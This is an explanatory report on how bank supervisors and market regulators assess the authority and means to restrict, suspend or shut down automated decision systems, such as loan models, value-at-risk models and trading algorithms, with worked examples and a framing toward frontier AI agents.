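# How bank supervisors assess intervention authority over automated decision systems, and what that implies for frontier AI

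## What intervention authority means in bank supervision

Intervention authority is the recognised power of a specified person or role to restrict, override, suspend or shut down an automated system. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, screen payments for fraud and trade in markets. Bank examiners ask management who may stop each system if it goes wrong, and how. In 2026, US examiners were asking this about AI in routine examinations, including whether a "kill switch" exists, according to Reuters reporting summarised in Tolomia (2026), *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus of every routine*.

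The question also applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of these models run as general-purpose agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions with tools across many kinds of task instead of serving one defined use. Somebody has to be able to stop these agents too. Unlike frontier developers, banks answer to officials who can inspect them and compel changes.

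### Examination, rules and guidance

A bank supervisor is a public body that oversees a bank's soundness and conduct, and its examiners are the officials who inspect the bank. The United States has several supervisors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees national banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, share the federal supervision of state-chartered banks. States also have their own agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

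Bank supervisors write rules and examine banks. They make rules in public, and each rule binds every bank within its scope. For example, the OCC and the FDIC proposed a rule on their own examiners' powers in October 2025, received 36 comments, and published the final text in the Federal Register (2026) on 1 September, effective 2 November. Examinations are private and cover one bank at a time. Examiners read the bank's records, question its staff, test its controls and report to its board. The OCC reports on most banks every 12 or 18 months and supervises the largest continuously.

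One commenter on the 2025 proposal complained that examiners' findings had shifted decisions from public rule-making to private supervision, bank by bank. The complaint has some merit, because an examiner who asks about a kill switch can change what a bank does even though nobody has written a rule about kill switches.

Supervisory guidance describes what a supervisor considers sound practice. Unlike a rule, it is not itself enforceable. The three federal agencies reissued their guidance on quantitative models in April 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors do not criticize a bank solely for departing from the recommended practices. The agencies may still act if a bank's poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice, so banks have reason to read guidance closely. The 2026 guidance excludes generative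 and agentic AI.

In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for those systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence" after a recent executive order. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks. Examiners can therefore ask a bank who may stop an AI agent, but neither document requires a particular answer.

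### From a finding to an order

An examiner who is not satisfied with the answer can respond with varying severity. The mildest response is a supervisory observation. The OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a manual the agency had not published before August 2026, requires examiners to put an observation in writing and make clear that the bank does not have to act on it. It also bars them from asking for a plan or tracking what the bank does next.

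A "matter requiring attention", or MRA, is a finding that the bank must correct. The examiner sets out the concern, its cause, its likely consequence, the corrective action and management's commitment to take that action. The commitment must include a time frame and name the people responsible. Examiners normally check progress every quarter and close the matter only after confirming that the correction works.

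If the bank fails to correct an MRA in time, the OCC can move to enforcement. The OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026) divides enforcement into informal and formal actions. The usual informal action is a memorandum of understanding, a confidential document between the bank and the agency. It is not legally binding, but a board's failure to honour it gives the agency strong evidence for harsher action. The usual formal action is a cease-and-desist order, which is public and enforceable in federal court. A bank that breaches the order can face money penalties, and a wilful breach is a ground for receivership, in which the government takes control of the bank. The OCC can skip steps when circumstances warrant it.

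A supervisor can use a cease-and-desist order to limit a bank's activities, presumably including its use of an automated system, but the process is slow. If the bank contests the order, the OCC must file charges, go through a hearing before an administrative law judge and issue a final decision. A temporary order takes effect at once, but it is mainly for emergencies such as likely insolvency or a heavy loss of assets. For a system that makes hundreds of decisions a day, the bank's own ability to stop it therefore matters more than the supervisor's.

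### The six parts

That internal power has six parts, and a bank needs all of them:

1. A named holder: a person or role, with a deputy for absences, who can take the decision to intervene.
2. A defined power: a statement of what the holder may do to the system, and whether anyone else has to agree.
3. A trigger: the event or measurement that obliges the holder to act, or at least to decide.
4. A technical means: the control that actually halts or limits the system.
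5. A fallback: the process that takes over when the bank suspends the system.
6. Evidence: tests and records which show that the other five work.

This division is analytical. The OCC covers similar ground in its November framework under other headings: who monitors the system and who is accountable for it, how the bank contains and recovers from a failure, and what evidence shows that the controls still work. The agency also suggests that a bank base the strength of its controls on the consequences of failure and the system's degree of autonomy, rather than on its technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

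### A loan system that rejects sound applicants

A hypothetical bank uses a system that decides 400 personal loan applications a day and normally approves 240. One Monday, its income data supplier starts sending monthly figures for some applicants in a field that used to hold yearly ones, so the system reads a $60,000 salary as $5,000. Approvals fall to 160 a day because the system now refuses 80 creditworthy applicants.

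Someone has to notice the fault, so the choice of what triggers an alarm matters. A standard check on a lending model, which the Federal Reserve calls outcomes analysis, compares the model's outputs with what happened later. This check would miss the fault almost entirely, because applicants the bank refuses never borrow from it, leaving no repayment or default to compare. The bank needs a different trigger, such as an approval rate at least ten percentage points below normal for a full day. Here the rate has dropped from 60% to 40%, so the alarm goes off on Monday evening.

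The alarm goes to the head of consumer lending, who has the authority to intervene under the bank's policy. If the policy had given that authority to a committee that meets once a month, the bank could have turned away some 1,600 sound applicants over twenty working days before anyone made a decision. Her authority must also cover the system itself, because if she could only reverse refusals on appeal, she would help the few people who complain while the system kept refusing the rest.

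On Tuesday morning she decides to suspend the system. If that requires a new software release and the next one is on Friday, her decision has no effect for three days, and another 240 people lose their loans. A switch that halts only the scoring can be almost as bad, because a separate program might keep sending the refusals already in its queue.

Once the system is stopped, somebody has to decide the applications that keep arriving. The bank's ten loan officers can each judge twenty a day, which is half of what comes in, so the backlog grows by 200 a day. This fallback is poor but usable for a short time. Without a fallback, stopping the system means stopping personal lending, and a manager who knows this will hesitate to stop it, however clear her authority looks on paper.

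Evidence that an intervention works is the easiest part to neglect, because its absence makes no difference on an ordinary day. Suppose a software upgrade disconnected the switch that stops the system. The bank would still have a holder, a power, a trigger and a fallback, but it would not discover the fault until it tried to stop the system. A drill after the upgrade would have found the fault in an afternoon.

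### Degrees of intervention

Restricting the system may be enough in this case, without suspending it. A restricted system keeps running but is allowed to do less. The fault in the data can only make an income look too low, so the system's approvals are still sound. The head of lending could let the approvals stand and send the 240 daily refusals to the loan officers, whose backlog would then grow by 40 a day instead of 200.

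An override changes one decision but not the system, so the next applicant with the same faulty data is also refused. Suspension temporarily stops all of the system's decisions. Because the bank expects to restart the system, someone must have the authority to do so and know what conditions must be met first. Permanent withdrawal retires the system, and the bank must then replace it or give up the activity. That choice can usually wait for a committee, provided one person can suspend the system in the meantime. A policy that gives someone authority to "intervene" without specifying which of these actions it covers leaves that authority undefined.

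Two common terms describe a person's role in overseeing an automated system. Human-in-the-loop means a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. Human-on-the-loop means a person monitors a running system with the authority and practical ability to intervene. At the invented bank, a loan officer who checks every refusal before it goes out is in the loop, and the head of lending who watches the approval rate is on the loop. Neither term specifies how much authority the person has. The loan officer might overturn twenty refusals in a day and suspect that something is wrong with the data, but still have no authority to suspend the system.

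### What an examiner can do about a missing part

Suppose an examiner visits before any of this happens, while the loan system is running well, and finds that nobody has tested the switch. The rule that took effect in November 2026 determines whether the examiner can require the bank to fix that. To issue an MRA, the examiner must show that the gap is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. The gap must also be one that "could reasonably be expected", under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions, to materially harm the bank's financial condition or create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. For an unsafe or unsound practice, which can support a cease-and-desist order, the harm must be "likely". Past material harm to the bank's finances also satisfies the harm part of either test. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable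 standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

Losing eighty borrowers a day might be material harm for a small lender with little other business, but the loss could be too small to notice in the accounts of a bank with many business lines. As a bank's size, complexity and other risks increase, OCC examiners apply a lower threshold of materiality and may look at a single business line, which partly addresses this problem.

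An actual violation of a banking law is a separate ground for an MRA. Under the Federal Register text, these laws include the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against lending discrimination, and the customers whose harm matters include loan applicants. If the wrongful refusals broke that act, in a pattern or with more than minimal effect on applicants, an examiner could issue an MRA without showing any damage to the bank's finances. But the violation must already have happened, so examiners can use this ground only after applicants have been harmed. The OCC and the FDIC also do not issue MRAs over federal consumer financial law at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, because Congress gave that supervision to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

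If neither ground holds, the examiner can only make a supervisory observation, which the bank may ignore, although the weakness can still count in the bank's ratings. Some commenters on the rule objected that weak policies and procedures are an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied that this did not match their experience. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators to scrap the higher bar, arguing that it could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

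The agencies maintain that the test for an MRA still lets examiners act early. Their example is Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. They argue that during 2022 examiners could have treated a sharp rise in interest rates as reasonably foreseeable and cited a bank for its exposure to one. A fault in a data feed is surely no less foreseeable. But its cost is much harder to estimate in advance, and an examiner who wants the switch tested has to argue that the cost would be material.

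## The power to restrict or withdraw a model

Banks have long experience of restricting quantitative models, which estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default or how much a trading portfolio could lose in a day. The practices a bank uses to check, limit and monitor these models are called model risk management. For fifteen years US banks built those practices around the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the agencies rescinded it and issued a much shorter text, SR 26-2. SR 11-7 is no longer in force, but it describes the work in more detail. It also states that control staff "should have the authority to restrict the use of models", a sentence that SR 26-2 lacks.

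### From inventory to withdrawal

A bank starts by listing its models in an inventory. Under the 2011 guidance, one party kept a list for the whole firm, with each model's purpose, its actual use, any restrictions, the people responsible and how long the bank expected it to stay valid. Whoever decides that a tool is not a model, or carries too little risk to list, exempts it from every later check, even though nobody has assessed its quality at this point. *Guideline E-23*, issued by Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), therefore asks for a robust process to approve and track exemptions.

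The bank then rates each model by how much damage it could do. In the 2026 US text, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies base a model's materiality on its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much of the bank's business depends on the output. A bank may do little more than list and monitor an immaterial model. In Canada the rating also determines how senior the person approving the model must be. A business unit that wants quick approval has a reason to rate its own model low, so Canadian reviewers can challenge the rating. *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), from the UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, likewise has independent staff reassess the rating.

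Validation normally comes before a model's first use. People who did not build the model examine its theory, data and test results. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that found significant deficiencies was to forbid use of the model, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until it had resolved them. If the faults were too severe to fix, the bank was to reject the model. UK and Canadian validators only recommend what to do, and a separate approver, often a committee, decides. OSFI lets the approver accept a model with known weaknesses if other controls compensate for them, or if the people involved justify using it anyway.

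Approval can come with limits. The bank in the earlier example might approve its loan system only for salaried applicants who want less than $20,000, because it has little data on anyone else. Under the 2011 guidance, control staff could impose such a limit and check that the business kept to it. They could also let a model run before validation was complete, but only temporarily and with safeguards such as a deadline for completing it. The 2026 text keeps this exception for cases such as an urgent business need, and suggests limits on use or closer monitoring in the meantime.

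Once a model is running, the bank compares its performance with thresholds set beforehand. It can also learn from overrides, cases in which staff set aside the model's output. Under the 2011 guidance, a high override rate was often a sign that a model needed revision. A loan officer who overturns twenty refusals in a day therefore at least leaves a record for someone with the authority to suspend the system. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two US texts, lists override analysis among the details that the agencies dropped.

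A bank whose model breaches a threshold can adjust the output, recalibrate the model, rebuild it or withdraw it. Adjustment is the least disruptive choice. If a model keeps underestimating losses, for example, the bank can add 10% to every estimate. But a bank can keep doing this for years instead of repairing the model. The Prudential Regulation Authority therefore asks firms to decide when prolonged adjustment should trigger a new validation, and to consider whether repeated corrections for the same weakness are a sign of a flawed design.

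OSFI gives the fullest account of withdrawal. The grounds for withdrawing a model include a severe performance failure, repeated breaches and excessive overrides. The bank should warn everyone affected, watch for effects on other systems that relied on the model, and keep the retired version for a time as a benchmark or fallback. OSFI also expects a contingency plan for a model that fails outright. The approver decides whether a model may stay in use. In the United States, the cover letter to the 2011 guidance made senior management responsible for steps such as restricting a model's use (sent to local banks in the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2011).

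All of this can be slow. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were supposed to review each model at least once a year. A yearly review is enough for a model used in an annual budget, but not for a system that makes loan decisions every day.

### Effective challenge

At each of these steps, the bank depends on someone being willing and able to object. US supervisors call this principle "effective challenge", meaning critical review of a model by competent, independent people with enough standing to get it changed. Suppose the loan system's developers trained it on data from five years in which unemployment stayed low. A reviewer without expertise may not notice that the data contain no recession. A reviewer with the expertise but a bonus tied to lending volume will notice, but may call it a minor limitation. An expert with no such stake will write a frank report, but the report changes nothing if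 the lending department can file it and launch on schedule.

Validators' standing is the condition closest to intervention authority, and the hardest to verify from an organisation chart. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested in 2011 that a bank could demonstrate it with a pattern of cases in which validation had led to a change in a model or its use. An examiner can count those cases, and a bank with none has either unusually good developers or weak validators.

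The people who use a model also challenge it, but the 2011 guidance warned that they are less likely to question a result that favours them. A lending department with sales targets will complain much sooner about a model that refuses too many applicants than about one that approves too many. Some users also take a run of good results as proof that the model is sound.

The three conditions were incentives, competence and influence in the 2011 text, and are expertise, independence and organisational standing in the 2026 text. Orrick reads the new version as playing down independence, because the agencies now say that the quality of validation depends on its rigour "rather than on organizational structure". The change is smaller than this wording suggests, because the 2011 text already let developers do some validation work if an independent party reviewed it, and told banks to judge independence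 by actions and outcomes. The agencies also deleted validators' "explicit authority to challenge developers and users" and control staff's authority to restrict a model, which is a greater loss.

A US bank can still give its validators a veto, and many will presumably keep the one they have, but that veto now rests on the bank's own policy. The closest requirement in the 2026 text is that challengers have the standing "to effect any change", and a bank could argue that a seat on a committee meets it.

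### The American guidance after April 2026

The 2026 definition of a model is narrower than the 2011 one, which covered any quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The new definition requires the method to be "complex" and omits mathematical theories. It also excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A rule that blocks every payment above $5,000 to a new payee would therefore fall outside the guidance, even if it stopped thousands of legitimate payments a day.

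The guidance is also aimed at fewer banks. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to those with more than $30 billion in total assets, although a smaller bank with unusually many or complex models may still need it. Orrick puts the earlier threshold at $1 billion, but the 2011 text gave no figure. All banks were expected to confirm that their practices matched its principles, though small banks could have simpler arrangements.

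There was a case for loosening the old guidance. Orrick reports complaints that it was working as a set of prescriptions, especially at community banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, notes that the agency had already had to tell community banks that they did not need to validate every model annually. A small lender with a few purchased models gains little from repeating a full validation each year. The bulletin also withdrew the handbook booklet on model risk, which OCC examiners had used as their own detailed reference.

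The agencies' promise not to criticise banks for departing from the guidance has two versions. The joint text states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's letter to the banks it supervises, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), adds the word "alone" after "guidance", which seems to allow criticism when a departure accompanies some other weakness. The joint text's footnote on violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices has a similar effect.

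Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other forms of AI, so some systems are, awkwardly, only partly covered. If a bank's AI agent consults a machine-learning credit score and then sends the customer a decision, the guidance covers the score but not the agent that acts on it. The agencies tell banks to rely on their general risk management for the excluded systems. In April they also planned a request for information on banks' use of AI.

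### Britain, Canada and the euro area

The UK principles, which took effect on 17 May 2024, cover fewer firms than the US guidance but more kinds of system. They apply to UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that are permitted to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. They cover every model that informs a business decision, including models with qualitative output. The Prudential Regulation Authority's summary, *SS1/23* (2023), applies them regardless of technology, including to AI. Firms should also consider applying the principles to complex rule-based systems that materially affect decisions. US agencies now exclude such systems if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies them.

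British validators cannot block a model on their own authority, but under the principles they should have access to the board or its committees, and the approver should make sure that the bank acts on their recommendations. When validation finds a significant deficiency, or a serious performance breach looks likely, the bank should consider restricting the model or prohibiting its use for specific purposes. A senior manager is accountable for the whole arrangement. The Prudential Regulation Authority adds that a control function's effectiveness depends on its stature and its authority, for example to restrict models.

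Canada's revised guideline, OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, will take effect on 1 May 2027 for all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers and the branches of foreign banks. The 2017 version addressed only deposit-taking institutions, according to the letter that accompanied the revision. The revised guideline's definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. Respondents to the consultation asked for a narrower definition, but OSFI replied that it had left the wording "intentionally broad". US supervisors responded to similar complaints in the opposite way.

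The euro area differs more fundamentally, because there the supervisor itself can refuse a model. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the area's largest banks, has a guide to the internal models that calculate how much capital a bank needs against losses on loans, on trading positions and from the failure of trading partners. EU law requires a bank to obtain permission before using such a model (ECB 2025). Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and a model that underestimates risk lets a bank hold less of it. The bank profits from that error, which is a good reason not to leave approval to the bank alone.

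The guide explains how the ECB interprets the law and intends to apply it, but it creates no power. When the ECB (2026) reviewed its supervisory publications in June 2026, it stressed that guides are non-binding and add no legal obligations. The guide's current version, 4.1, dates from 26 June 2026. It removes the material on estimating how much of an unused credit line a borrower will draw before defaulting, pending new guidelines from the European Banking Authority. The ECB (2026) kept a chapter on machine learning. *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, reports that the chapter's criteria include explainability and a justification for any added complexity.

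Under the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, if back-testing shows that a bank's trading-risk model is no longer accurate enough, the supervisor must either revoke permission to use it or impose measures to improve it promptly. This power does not cover the many models that have nothing to do with capital, such as those that only screen payments for fraud, because banks don't need such permission to use them.

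### Back-testing a trading model

Back-testing compares a model's forecasts with what then happened. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that it was "not a straightforward, mechanical process that always produces unambiguous results". But for one kind of model, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision had already made the consequences of back-testing results largely mechanical in 1996, and it revised the scheme in 2019. The Committee writes international standards for bank capital, which national authorities put into law.

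The model estimates value-at-risk. A one-day, 99% value-at-risk of $10 million means that the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in a hundred. A day with a larger loss is an exception. Over 250 trading days, about a year, a correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. The actual number varies by luck, and if exceptions are independent of each other, the probability of exactly k of them follows the binomial formula:

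P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250−k)

Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The formula gives an 8.1% chance of no exceptions, 20.5% for one and 25.7% for two. The Committee divided the possible counts into green, amber and red zones and attached a multiplier to each. The table's last column shows the probabilities for a faulty model, where the bank's losses exceed the estimate on 3% of days instead of 1%.

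| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Probability with a correct model | Probability with the faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| Amber | 5 | 1.70 | 6.7% | 10.9% |
| Amber | 6 | 1.76 | 2.7% | 13.8% |
| Amber | 7 | 1.83 | 1.0% | 14.8% |
| Amber | 8 | 1.88 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| Amber | 9 | 1.92 | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.025% | 22.1% |

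The multiplier scales the bank's capital requirement for trading risk. Under the 2019 standard, it applies to the 60-day average of a related measure, the estimated average loss on very bad days. If that 60-day average is $100 million, a bank in the green zone needs $150 million of capital for this part of its risk. With five exceptions it needs $170 million, and with ten it needs $200 million. The 1996 version used larger multipliers, from 3 in the green zone to 4 in the red.

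A correct model lands in the amber zone by chance about one year in nine. The Committee therefore presumes that the increase applies there, but the bank can rebut this by showing that its model is sound. In the red zone the increase is meant to be automatic, because a correct model would land there only about once in 4,000 years. The supervisor can also forbid the bank from using the model.

A separate test can end a bank's permission to use its model for part of its trading. Under the 2019 standard, supervisors approve models for individual trading desks, each a group of traders with a defined business. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in the past year, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, the bank must stop using the model to set that desk's capital and switch to the standardised approach, a formula written by regulators. Banks that use internal models also have to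 calculate the standardised figure for all their desks, so it is already available if a desk loses approval.

This arrangement has most of the six parts of intervention authority. The Committee fixed the trigger and its consequence before anyone knew which bank would fail the test, so a supervisor does not have to persuade a bank that ten exceptions are too many. A day on which the bank cannot calculate the estimate or the loss also counts as an exception, so the bank cannot avoid a bad result by losing the data.

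The drawback is that the trigger is imprecise. The faulty model in the table stays in the green zone about one year in eight, and it would exceed the desk-level limit of 12 exceptions in only about 4% of years. Even a desk whose losses exceed the estimate on 5% of days, five times the intended rate, has slightly less than an even chance of losing permission in a given year. The binomial calculation also assumes that exceptions are independent, but in a crisis they cluster. The 2011 guidance directed banks to check for this clustering as well as count exceptions.

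In early 2020, when the pandemic disrupted markets, several banks accumulated exceptions within weeks. The ECB temporarily lowered a different component of the multiplier to offset the increase these exceptions caused. EU legislators then allowed supervisors to disregard exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from deficiencies in the model. There were decent reasons for this, since higher capital requirements in a crisis can force banks to cut back just when markets need them. But it also shows that authorities can suspend a consequence set in advance when it would affect many banks at once.

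A desk can also keep trading after it loses permission. The loss changes how much capital the bank must hold against the desk's positions, and the count that leads to the loss can build up over a year.

### What the method takes for granted

Value-at-risk suits this treatment because the model has a defined purpose, which is to estimate one number for one portfolio over one day. Under both US texts, model development starts with a clear statement of purpose, and validators judge the model against it. When a bank uses an existing model for something new, the earlier validation is no longer enough to show that the model is fit for that use. If a system took on a new kind of task each day, validators would have no stable purpose to test it against.

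The error also has to be measurable soon enough to act on. A trading model can be checked against results every evening, but a model of mortgage defaults may take years to check, which is why the 2011 guidance called for early-warning measures alongside the long-run comparison. With the loan system, the bank never finds out which applicants were wrongly refused.

Finally, the method assumes that a person will review the estimate before it is acted on. The 2011 definition of a model ended with a reporting component that turns estimates into "useful business information", which implies that someone in the business will read it. That person can doubt a strange figure, ask for another estimate or override the result, which is partly why an annual review can be tolerable. When software acts on the estimate directly, nobody has that chance before the action takes effect. OSFI comes closest to recognising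 the problem. It asks model owners to consider alternative controls for autonomous models, but leaves each bank to decide what those controls should be.

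## How a trading algorithm is stopped

A trading algorithm can decide what to buy, at what price and in what quantity, and send the order to an exchange within milliseconds, before anyone can review it. Regulators have therefore written more exact rules for trading algorithms than for models. Firms must build in automatic limits, and in the EU and Britain they must also be able to cancel their orders in an emergency.

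The most detailed rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. It applies to investment firms and banks that trade by algorithm. Unlike the US guidance on models, RTS 6 is binding law. Britain kept it as domestic law after leaving the EU.

### The path of an order

Suppose a bank's client wants to buy 100,000 shares at about $50 each, a purchase of $5 million. A single order of that size would push up the price, so the bank's algorithm splits it into 200 orders of 500 shares, worth $25,000 each, and sends one every 30 seconds.

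Each order must first pass the bank's pre-trade controls, which automatically block an order before it reaches the market if it breaches a limit. Article 15 of RTS 6 lists them. A price collar blocks an order whose price is outside a set range, such as 3% either side of the last trade. A maximum order value and a maximum order volume block orders that are too large in money or in number of shares, for instance because someone typed three extra zeros. A message limit caps how often the firm can submit, change or cancel orders, so it catches an algorithm that floods the exchange without trading.

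These checks reject a bad order but leave the algorithm running. Article 15 also requires a repeated-execution throttle, which counts how many times the algorithm has applied its strategy. The throttle disables the trading system after a set number of executions, until a designated staff member turns it back on.

The exchange runs its own checks when the order arrives, including a cap on orders per second from each member. The order then trades at once or waits in the order book, the exchange's list of unfilled orders. Meanwhile, under Article 16, the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk control team must both monitor it in real time. Their system must produce an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it. Staff must then respond "as soon as possible", with no fixed time limit.

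In an emergency, a trading firm can use its kill functionality to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. Article 12 requires a firm to be able to cancel "any or all" of these orders immediately, on any or all exchanges. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, because without that information it could only cancel all of them.

If the firm fails to act, the exchange can. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), a companion text for exchanges, requires them to set policies on suspending members and cancelling orders. *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions* of the British version, reproduced in the FCA Handbook, lets an exchange suspend a member's access on its own initiative or at a regulator's request. The exchange also has its own kill functionality to cancel a member's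 unexecuted orders. A member can request the cancellation itself, which helps if its own connection has failed.

Trading halts, or circuit breakers, are the last safeguard, and they respond to price movements regardless of who caused them. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index in one day normally pauses trading in all shares for 15 minutes, and separate mechanisms cover individual shares. In the EU, exchanges set their own circuit breakers. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, drafted rules to streamline this process, according to Markets Media's *ESMA Delivers Rules on Single Volume Cap, SIs, Circuit Breakers*.

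A trading halt protects other investors more than the firm at fault, because it comes only after prices have moved a long way. An algorithm that buys far too many shares at ordinary prices may never trigger a halt.

### A loop that buys $1 million of shares a second

Suppose a software update breaks the link that reports completed trades to the bank's algorithm. The algorithm treats the client's order as unfilled and sends the same slice 40 times a second. At $25,000 a slice, it is sending $1 million of orders every second.

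Most of the pre-trade controls miss this. Each order, on its own, is identical to a correct one. It is at the market price, so it passes the price collar, and it is far below a maximum order value of, say, $250,000. The rate of 40 messages a second is also within a message limit of 100.

The throttle stops the repeated orders. The algorithm normally sends two orders a minute, and the bank has set the throttle at 20. The loop sends 20 orders, worth $500,000 in total, in half a second, and the trading system then shuts off.

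The same fault might keep resetting the throttle's count, so the bank should also limit the combined value of all the slices. A limit set at the client's $5 million blocks the 201st order, five seconds after the loop began. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA expects firms to check the running total, not only each slice, against the maximum order value in RTS 6, expressly to prevent loops.

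Without either control, the bank depends on a person. The alert may take five seconds. If the trader then needs 15 seconds to notice it, 20 to rule out an unusually busy market and 10 to operate the switch, the loop has run for 50 seconds. At 40 orders a second, each worth $25,000, it has sent $50 million in orders.

| What stops the loop | Time since it began | Orders sent | Value of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
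| Repeated-execution throttle | 0.5 seconds | 20 | $500,000 |
| Limit on combined value | 5 seconds | 200 | $5 million |
| A person using the kill functionality | 50 seconds | 2,000 | $50 million |

Fifty seconds is a quick reaction. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), assumes a two-minute delay in a similar calculation. A faulty algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, could send $720 million of orders before anyone detected the problem. A person who takes 50 seconds to react could keep the bank's loop to $5 million only if the loop sent no more than four orders a second.

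The bank could set the throttle even lower, but it might then stop legitimate trading. On a volatile day, 25 orders in a minute may be justified, and the throttle would disable the algorithm in the middle of a client's purchase. Someone would have to check the system and turn it back on, and after repeated false alarms that person may stop checking. RTS 6 gives no figure for any of these limits, so each firm has to decide how tight to make them.

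With a throttle, trading stops by default and the person with authority decides whether to resume it. In the loan example, any delay by the head of lending made things worse. Here, a delay may mean the bank misses some trades, but the loop sends no more orders. Article 15 treats single blocked orders similarly. A firm may submit one only for that specific trade and in exceptional circumstances, and only if the risk management team verifies the request and a designated individual authorises it.

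### Who can reach the switch

No firm can foresee every fault, so someone must be able to stop trading when the automatic limits miss a problem. The person who notices the problem may not have access to the kill functionality. Article 2 of RTS 6 addresses this for compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the law. At all times, they must either have direct access to the kill functionality or be in contact with the people who do. They must also have contact with those responsible for each trading system or algorithm.

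Article 2 comes close to legally requiring firms to name the people with intervention authority. A compliance officer has to contact a specific person, so the firm must know who can operate the switch at any given hour. If the only person with access goes on holiday, the firm is in breach until somebody else has access. It is hard to see how a firm of any size could comply without a list of names and deputies, although Article 2 doesn't mention one.

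The kill functionality rule in RTS 6 does not specify who has the authority to use the switch. A technician may be able to operate it but need permission from the head of trading first. Other parts of RTS 6 reduce this gap. Article 14 requires a policy on the use of the kill functionality. Article 16 requires the firm to test its communication channels, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in time during an emergency. Article 3 requires that risk and compliance staff have sufficient authority to challenge the people who run the algorithms. But RTS 6 does not give compliance officers the right to order a cancellation, so the firm's own policy has to settle whether they can.

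Under supervisory statement SS5/18 from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2018), a firm should assign ownership of its kill-switch controls and identify who has authority to restart trading. Risk managers should have authority to challenge algorithmic trading and "ultimately restrict" it. A senior manager is responsible for the activity as a whole, and firms must certify the staff responsible for algorithms as fit for the job.

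The PRA also defines a kill switch more broadly than Article 12 does. It expects manual and automated controls that stop trading or block a user's access, and that require a person to restart. Article 12 only requires a firm to cancel orders, which would not be enough in the example. If the trader cancels every waiting order but leaves the algorithm running, a new order arrives a fortieth of a second later. RTS 6 separately covers shutting down the algorithm, under the firm's business continuity arrangements.

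Both texts require evidence that the controls work. Under RTS 6, a firm must test them every year against twice the highest volume of messages and trades it handled in the previous six months. The PRA expects firms to assess how quickly the kill switch takes effect, which is the figure that matters most in a loop.

The US rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, takes a different approach because it was a response to some brokers letting customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's identifier without passing them through the broker's systems. Estimates of this "naked access" ranged from 10% to 38% of US share trading. A broker could be legally responsible for thousands of orders that it could not see or stop. Since 2011, brokers with direct access to an exchange have had to apply automatic checks to every electronic order, including limits on credit or capital and blocks on duplicate orders.

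These checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the broker must be able to monitor the controls directly, and only the broker may adjust them in real time. The broker can use software from an exchange or a supplier independent of the customer, provided it keeps that control. It may also hand some regulatory checks, but not the financial limits, to another broker who knows the ultimate customer better. One objection was that the checks would remove the speed advantage on which some small brokers' business depended. The SEC accepted this, but judged that the lower risk to everyone else justified the loss.

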